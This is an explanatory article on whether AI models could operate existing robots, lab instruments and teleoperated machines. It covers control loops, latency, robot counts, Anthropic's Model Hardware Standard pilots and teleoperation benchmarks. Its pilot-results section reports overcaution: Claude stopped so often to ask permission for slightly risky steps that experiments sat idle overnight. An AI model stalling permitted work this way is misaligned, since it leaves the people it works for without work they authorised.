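# Could AI systems do physical work with the robots and remotely controlled equipment that already exist?

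## What does it take to operate a machine from a distance?

Operating a machine from a distance means reading its sensors over a connection and sending commands back to its motors. When a person does this, engineers call it teleoperation. A computer program that does it is called a controller, or a policy by researchers who train such programs. Most controllers work with one type of machine and do only a few jobs. With general-purpose AI models, which are large models such as Claude or GPT that learned mainly from text, images and code, a single program might be able to operate many kinds of existing machines.

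How much that would matter depends on what keeps today's robots from doing more. If the limit is control, better AI could make existing machines useful about as quickly as software spreads, but if it is hardware, someone must first design, build and deliver new machines. *Robotics* (2017), an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), said that the hardware was more or less ready and the software had to catch up. *Robotic hardware*, a technology forecast from GESDA, also describes software as long having been the biggest bottleneck, but predicts that robots will need better manipulators, touch sensors and batteries too.

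In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026) considers what would follow if control of a robot were enough for an AI to work with it. AI agents already use calculators, web search and whole computers as tools, and a robot can be another. A robot's intelligence now mostly runs on the robot itself and is customised to that type of machine, so each improvement takes a deliberate engineering project. A general-purpose model runs in the cloud and isn't tied to a particular body. To connect a robot to such a model, its owner would only need a software update that sends out sensor data and accepts motor commands. Isola compares Claude to a puppeteer, with every internet-connected robot, including cars and factory arms, as a possible puppet.

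His claim is about how fast abilities spread, and he grants that robots under such models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also names two obstacles, the delay between commands and doubtful reliability, and has a hunch that engineers will overcome both. His premise that existing machines are good enough is also a hunch, for which he offers recent demonstrations but no survey of hardware.

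A contributor to the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that because people can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms by teleoperating robots, a program that operated the same robots as well as a practised person would do the same work with no change to the machines. Others in the thread object that affordable robots are slow and fragile, and that a human worker is often cheaper. The teleoperation argument does not answer these objections, because it shows what a robot can do but not what an hour of its work costs.

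### The control loop

Suppose a robot arm on a table has to pick up a cup in front of it, with a camera overhead. The camera takes a picture, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. From these readings, the controller calculates that the gripper is twenty centimetres to the left of the cup, and it sends a command to move a little to the right. New readings show that the gap has shrunk to fifteen centimetres, and the controller calculates the next command from there. Once the gripper surrounds the cup, it closes until a force reading rises, and then the arm lifts. A final picture shows whether the gripper is holding the cup.

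Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding, commanding, moving and sensing again a closed loop. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define a closed loop as one in which the controller's output feeds the machine and the machine's output feeds the controller. Without the return path from machine to controller, the loop is open. An open-loop arm would run through a movement fixed in advance, so its gripper would close on air if someone had nudged the cup. Feedback makes a system insensitive to such disturbances and to faults in its own parts, so a slightly inaccurate arm can still do accurate work. But feedback can also carry sensor noise into the movement and produce oscillations, for example when corrections arrive late and the arm keeps overshooting.

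A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, and their number is roughly its number of powered joints. An arm needs six to place a gripper at any point and angle, three for position and three for orientation. The gripper, hand or tool at the end of an arm is called its end effector. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a Franka Panda arm with seven degrees of freedom, a Unitree Go2 quadruped with 12 and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29.

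A controller can command a machine at different levels, and the level it uses is called the control interface. At the lowest level, it sets the torque of every motor. At a higher level, it might specify only a movement of the end effector, such as "five centimetres forward", and leave the joint angles to other software, or it might give a quadruped a walking speed and direction. At a still higher level, it gives an instruction in words. At these higher levels, another controller, built earlier for that body, handles the fast and delicate part. Berman and colleagues found that the same AI model can look weak or strong depending on the interface.

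### Why some machines can wait

Latency is the delay between a sensor reading and the command sent in response. The network and the controller's computing time both add to it. How much latency a machine can tolerate depends on what happens while it waits for a command.

For a machine that must balance, it falls. The simplest case is a rod standing upright on a cart. In the worked example *Stabilizing an inverted pendulum (cartpole problem)* the rod is one metre long and starts with a lean of 0.1 radian, a little under six degrees. With no correction, its lean after t seconds is

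0.05·e^(t√10) + 0.05·e^(−t√10) radians.

The shrinking term soon vanishes and the growing term doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The formula gives a lean of 7.6 degrees after a quarter of a second and 14.5 degrees after half a second. At one second it gives 68 degrees, which is far too large for a small-angle formula to be accurate, but the rod can't be recovered by then anyway. A legged robot has the same difficulty with many more joints. Berman and colleagues say that controlling the joints of their legged robots in real time requires roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The rod's lean grows by less than a thousandth in 12 milliseconds, so each correction can be tiny. Language models issue commands hundreds of times too slowly to control joints in real time.

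An arm on a fixed base stays where it is when the operator stops moving it, so the operator can wait for a delayed picture. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three people at MIT use a mechanical arm with six degrees of freedom to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and lower a plate over a peg. They saw the work only on a television screen, 3.5 seconds late, and felt no force from the arm. In the tighter version of the peg task, a half-inch peg had to enter a hole an eighth of an inch wider. The operators could do all these tasks by moving a little, stopping until the picture caught up, and moving again. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, as William Ferrell had found earlier with a simpler device, and the delay affected the final precise positioning most.

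The result is old and is based on three people, but it doesn't depend on the operator being human. It applies only when the objects stay still, because an operator who moves and then waits can't catch a falling cup.

A walking robot can tolerate delay if its control is split between two controllers. A fast one keeps the robot balanced, while a slow one, possibly far away, only gives directions. Those directions can arrive a second or more late without the robot falling over, though it may still walk into something. Berman and colleagues steered their quadruped this way, using a ready-made gait controller that accepts forward, sideways and turning speeds. They note that such controllers are widely available for commercial quadrupeds.

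### Three ways to make a controller

An engineer can write the controller by hand. The most common design, according to Åström and Murray, is the PID controller, which adds up corrections proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the speed at which the error is changing. One correction may not be enough to balance the rod. A push proportional only to the lean never brings the rod to rest, however strong the push, but the rod can settle if the controller also corrects for the speed of the lean. For the cup, an engineer might write a program that finds the cup's coordinates, computes a path, closes the gripper and lifts. Such programs are fast and people can inspect them, but they cover only the situations the engineer thought of.

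A controller can also learn from demonstrations. A person teleoperates the arm through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given one of the recorded images, it outputs nearly the movement that the person made. Training for vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction, usually begins this way. This method avoids having to describe objects such as cups in code, but it requires people to supply the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, collected 200 for each task on which they trained their comparison policies. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, names the expense of robot data as a reason why robots have not yet gained from scale as language models have. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026),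 when one policy was trained on several different subtasks, performance collapsed on those with the fewest demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, needs no demonstrator. A program moves a simulated robot, at first almost at random, and a scoring rule rewards, say, each second the robot stays on its feet. Training makes high-scoring movements more likely, and after many simulated falls engineers copy the controller onto the real machine. Simulation can replace much real-world experience. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department reports that researchers taught a robot dog parkour with AI-generated images and no real-world data. Someone must still build the simulated world and choose a score that rewards the intended behaviour, and the controller will also learn any errors in how the simulator models friction or contact.

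A single robot may contain all three kinds: a hand-written motor controller, a gait learned in simulation that runs on top of it, and an arm policy learned from people.

### Four conditions for useful work

For an AI system to do physical work with a machine that already exists, four things have to be true at once.

1. The body is capable: under good control, its joints, sensors and end effector can do the task, and can do it for long enough without breaking.
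2. The controller is capable: it can produce the right commands from the readings that the machine actually supplies.
3. The connection is usable: the machine accepts outside commands at a suitable control interface, with tolerable latency, and its owner permits the access.
4. Enough machines stand in the right places, since a welding arm in a car plant does nothing for a laboratory that needs samples moved.

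A capable body, a usable connection and a competent controller are separate requirements, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A video of a teleoperated robot folding a shirt shows a capable body and a usable connection, but it is not evidence about any AI controller. If a person fails at a task while working through a robot's cameras, the body may be at fault, but so may a blurred picture or the missing sense of touch. A high success rate, the share of attempts in which the whole task was completed, is evidence about a controller only on the body and tasks tested. The number of installed robots does not show how many a distant program could command.

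### The arithmetic of long tasks

Useful work usually takes many steps, so a high success rate on each step can still mean a low one for the whole job. If a task has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent and can't be repaired, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

If the robot can detect a failed step and retry it once, the step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The ten-step task then succeeds about 97.5% of the time.

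| Steps | 95% per attempt, no retry | 95%, one retry | 80% per attempt, no retry | 80%, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99% | 33% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 11% | 66% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 1% | 44% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% | near 0% | 13% |

These figures assume a perfect judge of success, and a robot has no such thing; it may close its gripper and not register that the cup slipped out. Wang and colleagues put the judge into the formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt works, a the chance that the judge is right, and k the number of attempts allowed. The robot tries again whenever the judge reports failure, rightly or wrongly, which has probability r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a. A step succeeds on a given attempt if every earlier attempt led to another try and this one both works and passes the judge. Adding up the possibilities gives

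p·a·(1 − r^k)/(1 − r).

With a judge that is right 93% of the time, the ten-step task at 95% per attempt succeeds about 85% of the time with one retry and 96% with up to five attempts. In the paper's own example, a task with five steps at 80% per attempt succeeds 33% of the time without retries and 91% with up to five attempts. Retries don't improve the success rate if the judge guesses at random.

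The 93% figure comes from a test on 90 moments sampled from three robots, and every error was a failed or unfinished action that the judge passed as a success. Such errors are worse than false alarms. *From Dialogue to Execution* points out that a false alarm uses up at most the remaining retries, while a false success sends the robot on to the next step before the last one is done.

The formula also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. *From Dialogue to Execution* makes the same assumption for a task in which a robot inserts two strawberries, with a 30% chance of success per attempt and up to three attempts per strawberry. Each insertion then succeeds 66% of the time, and the whole task about 34%. For six strawberries, the estimate for the whole task drops to 6%. These estimates are too high for a robot that repeats the same mistake. *Remember What Changes the Odds*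 (2026) proves an upper limit for the case where each subtask has one correct strategy and the robot cannot learn from failure. If its initial choice for each subtask is right with probability 0.7, it completes ten subtasks at most 0.7^10, or 3%, of the time, however often it retries.

Measurements suggest that real controllers do much worse on multi-step tasks than they would if each step succeeded or failed independently. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark run mainly in simulation, gave learned policies tasks of one to ten pick-and-place steps. The policies succeeded in 85.4% of single-step tasks, so independence would predict 73% at two steps and 45% at five, but they managed only 26.9% and zero. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar instructions rather than accumulated errors, because the policies were trained mostly on short tasks. When a separate AI model split the instruction into single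 steps, checked each from a camera image and ordered retries, success rose to 58.4% at two steps and 8.3% at five. Five-step success reached only 11.1% even when the system was given the correct list of steps and checked each one against the simulator's true state. The policies spent much of their time moving aimlessly around an object they could not reach, and often did the same when they retried.

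## Which machines already exist, and which can software command?

Industrial robots, most of them jointed arms, are the largest group of machines that can lift and handle objects under program control. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that five million were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots that year, nearly three in five of them in China. Chinese factories already held around two million, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The worldwide stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 old robots must have gone out of service. The stock was less than half as large seven years earlier, so at least half of today's robots are no more than seven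 years old.

Of the new robots, 59% went into handling and machine tending (putting parts into another machine and taking them out) and 16% into welding and soldering, according to the federation's figures in Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

For most other types, the available figures are sales, which don't show how many machines still work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports almost 250,000 robots sold in 2025 for professional use outside manufacturing, 117,500 of them for transport and logistics. These totals cover a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. It also warns against comparing reports from different years. For example, the reported 21% growth in transport and logistics robots implies sales of about 97,000 in 2024, but the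 federation's *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*, published a year earlier, gave 102,900.

Counts of humanoid robots differ by more than that. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists shipments of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives the market researcher IDC's count of nearly 25,000. Differing definitions probably explain part of the spread. The federation's figure for all of 2025 is about 7,000, but it covers only full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres that buyers want for commercial work. ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports the newest count, from Counterpoint, of more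 than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, which is under 1% of the number of industrial robots.

Few of these humanoids do factory work. Most of the recent growth, according to ITHome, came from robots working as guides and attendants in parks, shops and other public places, and the Chinese maker AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse projects were mostly still trials. Unitree, the Chinese company whose quadruped and humanoid Berman and colleagues used, earned 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education, as eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports from the company's stock-market filing. Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Jiemian's *Unitree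 Technology plans IPO filing in Q4* reports that about 80% of the quadrupeds went to research, education and consumers, and the rest to industrial work such as inspection and firefighting.

| Machine | Newest count | What it can physically do | Where it stands | How it usually takes commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million at work in 2025, per International Federation of Robotics | Lift, place, weld and load, fast and repeatably, within reach of a fixed base | Factories, mostly bolted down, often behind fences | Teaching pendant, maker's programming language, factory control system |
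| Transport and warehouse robots | 117,500 sold in 2025, per International Federation of Robotics | Carry goods over flat floors; most have no arm | Warehouses, factories, hospitals | Fleet software on the site's own network |
| Humanoids | Over 38,000 shipped January–September 2026, per ITHome | Walk or roll, gesture, handle light objects | Laboratories, schools, parks, shops, some factories | Handheld remote or maker's programming interface |
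| Quadrupeds | 33,294 sold by Unitree alone, 2023–2025, per China Daily | Cross stairs and rough ground with cameras or small loads | Laboratories, homes, some industrial sites | Handheld remote or maker's programming interface |
| Farm robots | Almost 19,500 sold in 2024, per International Federation of Robotics | Milk cows, tend crops | Barns and fields | Maker's own software |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 sold in 2025, per International Federation of Robotics | Move fine instruments inside a patient | Operating theatres | Surgeon's console, in a closed system |
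| Laboratory instruments | No separate figure in the federation's releases | Pipette, heat, spin, measure, move sample plates | Benches and enclosed cells | Maker's program on a nearby computer, sometimes a programming interface |
| Drones | No figure in the federation's releases | Fly, film, carry small loads | Outdoors, wherever an owner takes them | Radio controller; many also accept a route from software |
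| Mining and construction machines | No figure in the federation's releases | Dig, haul and lift by the tonne | Mines and building sites | Levers in a cab; remote versions use a radio controller or the site's closed network |

### From existing to reachable

A machine may not be programmable, or it may be programmable but have no way to receive a program from a distant computer. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the definition of the standards body ISO, under which an industrial robot must be a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", so all five million industrial robots can run a new program.

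The usual way of programming a factory arm would not be enough for an AI agent, however. A technician stands beside the arm and uses a teaching pendant, a handheld panel with buttons and a screen, to move it to a series of points and store them. The arm then repeats that path for months. Its joint sensors keep it on the path, but it cannot detect whether a part has shifted. To correct for a shifted part, an agent needs a camera or another sensor on the workplace, and an interface that accepts new targets while the arm is running. Many installed arms lack one or both. The fence also limits the work, because parts have to come to the arm and opening the gate normally stops it.

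Connecting an AI agent to a suitable modern arm takes little code. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a library from Amazon Web Services that lets an agent use a UR10e, an arm from the Danish maker Universal Robots, as a tool. A developer tries an instruction such as "load the bracket into the fixture" on a simulated arm, then changes one setting to send the same commands to a real one. Robots on the same local network exchange messages directly, fast enough for teleoperation. If they are in different places, the messages can go through Amazon's cloud, where each robot has its own security certificate. The guide gives no success rates.

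Factories commonly keep their control networks apart from the internet, since an intruder who can move a welding arm can injure someone or stop production. All About Industries reports that the robotics federation expects office computing and factory control systems to become more closely connected, and demands for safety and security to rise as they do. The federation's release on the five million robots doesn't give the number that have a network connection or the number that would accept a command from outside the plant.

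The International Federation of Robotics reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, several times the total stock of industrial robots. Many of these household robots connect to a home network, but most can do little besides clean a floor or mow a lawn.

Software can often reach a laboratory instrument only through the computer that controls it. Agilent's BenchCel, for example, moves plates of samples between a stack and other devices. According to Agilent's *Software error messages*, a computer controls the BenchCel through a serial cable or an Ethernet link. An AI agent would first need access to that computer. Agilent's *BenchCel Microplate Handler User Guide* also describes a clear safety shield and an interlock circuit that must be closed before the machine will run, so if the shield has been left off, a person must come and fit it.

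Laboratories were linking such devices well before AI agents appeared. Biosero's *Green Button Go Drivers* advertises ready-made connections to more than 350 devices common in laboratory automation, but each connection links only one device to Biosero's scheduling software.

An excavator with plain hydraulic levers has no input for software until somebody fits powered valves or motors to its controls. A remotely operated excavator already has that equipment, but it may accept commands only from its own radio controller. In that case, an outside program needs either help from the maker or a device that imitates the controller's signals.

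### How new equipment gets connected to an agent

Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026. MHS is a common method for connecting AI models to devices, and it works with models from any company and any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia.

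Each device gets a driver, software that translates between a computer and the hardware. An MHS driver offers two kinds of simple commands, "read" (such as getting a temperature) and "write" (such as setting one). Every driver also announces its device in the same format, so an agent can find a heater and a robot arm on the network without special code for each pair of machines.

Besides a device's commands, an agent needs to know things like how heavy an arm is or that a lens will crack if it touches the sample. People have kept such knowledge in paper manuals or in their heads. The device's owner writes it into the driver in ordinary language, if necessary by answering an AI agent's questions, and the driver turns it into a reference file. The file lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude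 To Work With Robots* describes an arm maker restricting the speed and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. QuEra, a quantum computer company that took part in the preview, says in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, so the limits don't depend on the model's judgement.

An agent can then send commands through the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to software tools), by typing at a command line, or by writing code files. When a job has to run faster than the model can reason, the model writes a script of driver commands, and the devices carry it out without waiting for the model at each step. Anthropic describes Claude nudging a laser, checking through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeating this until it could write a script that aligned the laser in a single command.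 The work is divided much as it was with the quadruped, which used a ready-made gait controller, except that here Claude wrote the fast controller itself.

Shared interfaces for instruments existed before MHS. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by the Italian software company noze, cites SiLA 2, a laboratory standard from 2018, and OPC UA, an industrial one. It identifies the new element in MHS as a description of the device, including its physical constraints, that a language model can read. On 29 August, noze found no public specification, licence or written security model for MHS. Anthropic intends to make the standard open source after the preview but gave no date at the launch.

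### The first results

All the results so far come from Anthropic and the partners to whom it gave early access, and no outside group has repeated them.

The best documented one concerns a laser. QuEra's computers control atoms with lasers whose frequency must stay almost perfectly constant. Vibration or a change of temperature can throw a laser off, and it may then settle at a wrong frequency where it looks stable. An expert needs five to ten minutes to bring it back. Four specialists had earlier written a recovery script that, according to noze, worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. (QuEra says that this script took two to three weeks to write; noze says several months.)

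QuEra then gave the problem to Claude, on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Claude proposed a recovery procedure, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised the procedure. It repeated this hundreds of times, mostly overnight, while engineers set the scope and reviewed the steps. The new script reads the instruments first and chooses a procedure to suit the fault, instead of following a fixed sequence as the earlier script did.

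In the final test, the team disturbed the laser 100 times in each of seven ways, and the script recovered the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. It took one to six seconds to correct easy faults and 10 to 14 seconds to correct the hardest ones. It also recovered all 43 times that the laser slipped by itself during the pilot. QuEra notes that no AI took part in these recoveries. The 99.3% is the success rate of a conventional program that Claude wrote, so it shows that an AI model can build a very good controller for this machine, but it doesn't measure how well the model would operate the machine directly.

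The task also suits this method unusually well, for two reasons that don't apply to picking up a cup. First, a script can check the laser's frequency against an absolute reference. This is a nearly perfect test of success, which robots with cameras lack, and in the 700 trials the script never reported a false recovery. Second, a failed attempt breaks nothing and takes a few seconds.

Claude did stay in the loop for a second job, tuning the twelve settings that keep the laser steady. It tried about 12,500 combinations and undid every one that made the laser lose its frequency. Measured with an instrument that Claude could not influence, its settings performed as well as an experienced specialist's across most of the range, and they suppressed a disturbance near 220 kilohertz that the specialist's tuning had left behind. But Claude could not work out the cause when the hardware malfunctioned,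 according to noze's summary of QuEra's account. It also stopped so often to ask permission for slightly risky steps that some experiments sat idle all night.

The biotechnology company Genentech saw the same weakness when Claude handled liquids. Its researchers had Claude run a standard protein measurement with a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude found reasonable pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution, and it recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip. Then bubbles formed in the protein solution and interfered with the sensors. Claude mistook the resulting errors for a software fault and tried again in the same well, which stirred up more foam. Retrying therefore lowered the chance of success, contrary to what the formulas for repeated attempts assume. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports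 that human experts had to step in. They explained that the cause was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later runs.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safety limits by creating six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The test was small and the researchers chose the faults in advance, so it doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought to write into a driver. In the experiment itself, which measured how a response changes with dose, the agent rejected its first plate because the readings had saturated, then ran a second at lower concentrations without help. Anthropic says the work went about three times faster than before.

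Anthropic claims that MHS cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to "hours or minutes". Judging by these pilots, minutes seem realistic for an addition to a working system, while a new set-up takes hours or days. Carnegie Mellon's team took about eight hours to connect a pipetting robot, a plate reader, an arm and cameras, according to noze. At the University of Washington, one doctoral student connected six instruments in under a week. At Janelia, adding a camera to a microscope already on the system took minutes, when it had once taken days.

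The standard does not cover equipment without a programming interface, though this limit may not be strict. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader had only a program with on-screen windows and buttons, but the team wrote a driver for it, presumably one that operates the program as a person would. A centrifuge with a dial and a mechanical timer has no program for a driver to operate. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build programming interfaces into new products and to add MHS connections to existing ones.

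## What can robots do when a person operates them remotely?

An interface to a machine is of little use if the machine can't do the job. Teleoperation is a way to test whether it can. If a person can do a task through the robot's own cameras and motors, the hardware is good enough for that task and only control is missing.

When a remotely operated robot fails at a task, its hardware may still be capable of it, because the failure may be due to the operator's limited view, the missing sense of touch or delay. A success shows only that the robot could do that task under those conditions. The demonstrator may have chosen an easy task, arranged the scene beforehand or shown the one good take out of twenty. A single success also doesn't show how fast the robot could work over a whole shift or how soon its gears would wear out. If the operator stands beside the robot and looks directly at the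 table, the demonstration doesn't test the robot's cameras.

Saying that only control is missing can also understate what a program would need. The operator knows from a lifetime of practice how cloth folds and what a full cup weighs, and can guess at what the cameras don't show. A program that receives the same pictures may lack that knowledge. Successful teleoperation therefore proves that a suitable controller for the robot is possible, since a human brain served as one, but not that anyone can build an artificial one soon.

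Makers' videos are weak evidence of what a robot's body can do or how well it can act by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them in October 2026 and found that five didn't state whether the robot was acting by itself. Only three, all from the company Figure, claimed full autonomy. Who was steering hardly matters for judging the body, but the number of failed takes does. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer recalls that Waymo's driverless cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

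### Bare hands, remote control and programs compared

PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) is a benchmark that the company Positronic Robotics runs on a real robot. It tests order picking, in which an arm with a two-finger gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries one at a time from one bin to another. The launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, compares people using their hands, people operating the arm remotely, and four learned controllers running the same arm. People moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 by operating the arm, while the best controller moved 64. People moved every item with either method, but the best controller moved 48.5% of them before time ran out.

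Teleoperation was 4.0 times slower than bare hands, and the best controller was 5.2 times slower than teleoperation, or about 21 times slower than hands. The controller and the teleoperator used the same arm and gripper, so the gap between them comes entirely from control. A program that matched the teleoperator would move five times as many items in the same time with no new hardware. The gap between teleoperation and bare hands comes from the robot's body and the operator's interface together, and these figures can't separate their effects.

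In the full analysis, Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, used a measure that combines speed and reliability. Let F(t) be the share of items that reach the second bin within t seconds. The average time per item, up to a limit of 240 seconds, is then the area above that curve:

∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt.

An item that the robot drops out of reach adds the full 240 seconds. On this measure, teleoperators needed 10.5 seconds per item, and the two best control programs needed about 77 seconds, roughly seven times as long. The teleoperators' figure comes from 396 runs. During the programs' runs, the person supervising the robot didn't know which program was active.

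The test covers only one arm, one kind of movement and four familiar objects. Arkhangelskiy trained all four controllers on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations, with default settings, and warns that tuning could change their ranking. The gap of five to seven times therefore applies to those controllers, and a better one could narrow it on the same arm. The controllers were also sensitive to small changes in the setup. One controller's completion rate was 22 percentage points lower when the camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides, a change that a human operator wouldn't notice, according to the launch post.

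If one group of operators fails where another succeeds with the same robot, the body can't be to blame. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, supply such a case. They chose ten household tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water, opening a box and scooping rice. People did each task 40 times by hand and 40 times with each of four methods of operating the same pair of robot arms:

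- In the virtual-reality method, the arms follow the operator's tracked hand movements.
- With GELLO, the operator moves a small copy of the robot's arms, and the robot follows.
- FACTR works in the same way, but motors in the small arms let the operator feel the forces on the robot.
- The researchers' own method adds a neural network, trained on earlier successes and failures, which makes the small arms harder to move when the task seems about to go wrong.

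People using their bare hands succeeded in 397 of 400 attempts. Operators controlling the robot arms succeeded in 309 (77%) with virtual reality, 328 (82%) with GELLO, 360 (90%) with FACTR and 394 (98.5%) with the assisted method. A test using only virtual reality would have understated how well these arms can do household tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to missing force feedback, because operators who couldn't feel a collision often triggered an emergency stop. A program shared control in the assisted method, so that result doesn't measure human skill alone, but it shows that the arms can do all ten tasks reliably.

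However, the three unassisted methods took between 4.4 and 17 times as long as bare hands, depending on the task, and the assisted method took between 3.7 and 9.2 times as long. These times leave out failed attempts, so the actual time needed per finished task is somewhat higher.

Zhou and colleagues cite ALOHA, a low-cost, open-source system with two arms, as a typical example of this design, in which one set of arms copies another. A later version, Mobile ALOHA, adds a moving base. Researchers use such systems largely to record demonstrations for training, and each successful recording also shows that the hardware can do the task when a person controls it. Tests of the resulting controllers have often involved few trials. Arkhangelskiy lists about 25 trials per task for ALOHA and 20 for Mobile ALOHA, but only five for cooking shrimp. Even a perfect score in five trials would be weak evidence,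 since a robot that succeeds 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Surgical robots are an older and more established use of teleoperation. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared moving an instrument by hand and by remote control in an eye-surgery task. By the fourth trial, the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds by remote control. Teleoperators moved the tip along a shorter path but at about a quarter of the speed, and they made 58 separate movements, compared with 16 or 17 by hand. The difference in time shrank by about 27 seconds per trial, so part of it was due to lack of practice, but the difference in tip speed did not detectably shrink.

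| Task | Bare hands | Person operating a robot | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one item between bins (*Introducing PhAIL*) | 2.7 s | 10.9 s | 4.0 times |
| Take a pen from a holder, uncap it and put it down (Zhou and colleagues) | 7 s | 31–52 s | 4.4–7.4 times |
| Fold a towel (Zhou and colleagues) | 22 s | 157–234 s | 7.1–11 times |
| Scoop rice into a cup (Zhou and colleagues) | 11 s | 41–74 s | 3.7–6.7 times |
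| Pick up a spoon (Zhou and colleagues) | 19 s | 174–328 s | 9.2–17 times |
| Move an instrument inside the eye (*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*) | 37 s | 111 s | 3.0 times |

Sometimes the robot itself is part of the problem. In *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* (2024), 37 people performed a manual task directly and through a conventional industrial robot. They could do the task through the robot, but it took much longer, and the researchers concluded that they needed an arm designed for the task. So the millions of arms in factories may not suit every job that a person can do with one in a laboratory.

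The time a task takes under remote control is only an upper limit on the time the robot needs. Operators watching on a screen hesitate and move in short stages. Factory arms following stored paths move much faster, and a program with exact readings from every joint might also drive an arm faster than any remote operator can.

### Strangers at the controls

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition with $10 million in prizes sponsored by the Japanese airline All Nippon Airways, tested teleoperated robots under conditions that ruled out most of the tricks used in demonstration videos. Seventeen teams brought robots to a convention centre in California for the final in November 2022. Judges operated the robots after 45 minutes of training with each team's system. According to the winning team's account, *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), each team learned who its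 judge would be only an hour before the run, and the judge could see and hear the arena only through the robot. The team couldn't help once the run began.

The judge had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in a fixed order. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) gives the completion rates for the 12 best teams. All of them completed the first four tasks, which were to drive to a desk, introduce oneself to a person there, repeat the instructions and operate a switch. The completion rates for the other six tasks were 96% for driving through a door to the next station, 79% for telling a full canister from empty ones by its weight, 71% for placing it in a slot, 63% for driving through a narrow passage, 42% for removing a screw with a power drill and 25% for picking out a rough stone by touch alone.

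Those last figures make the drill and the stones look harder than they were, because many runs had ended or run out of time before reaching them. Robots succeeded 67% of the time when they reached the drill and 60% of the time when they reached the stones.

Four teams completed all the tasks. The winner, NimbRo from the University of Bonn, took 5 minutes 50 seconds, while the fourth team took 24 minutes 47 seconds on the same course with a similarly inexperienced operator. NimbRo averaged 35 seconds per task, which Behnke and colleagues estimate is not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly. Half of the tasks consisted of driving or talking, where remote control adds little time, so this estimate doesn't conflict with the much larger slowdowns for folding and scooping.

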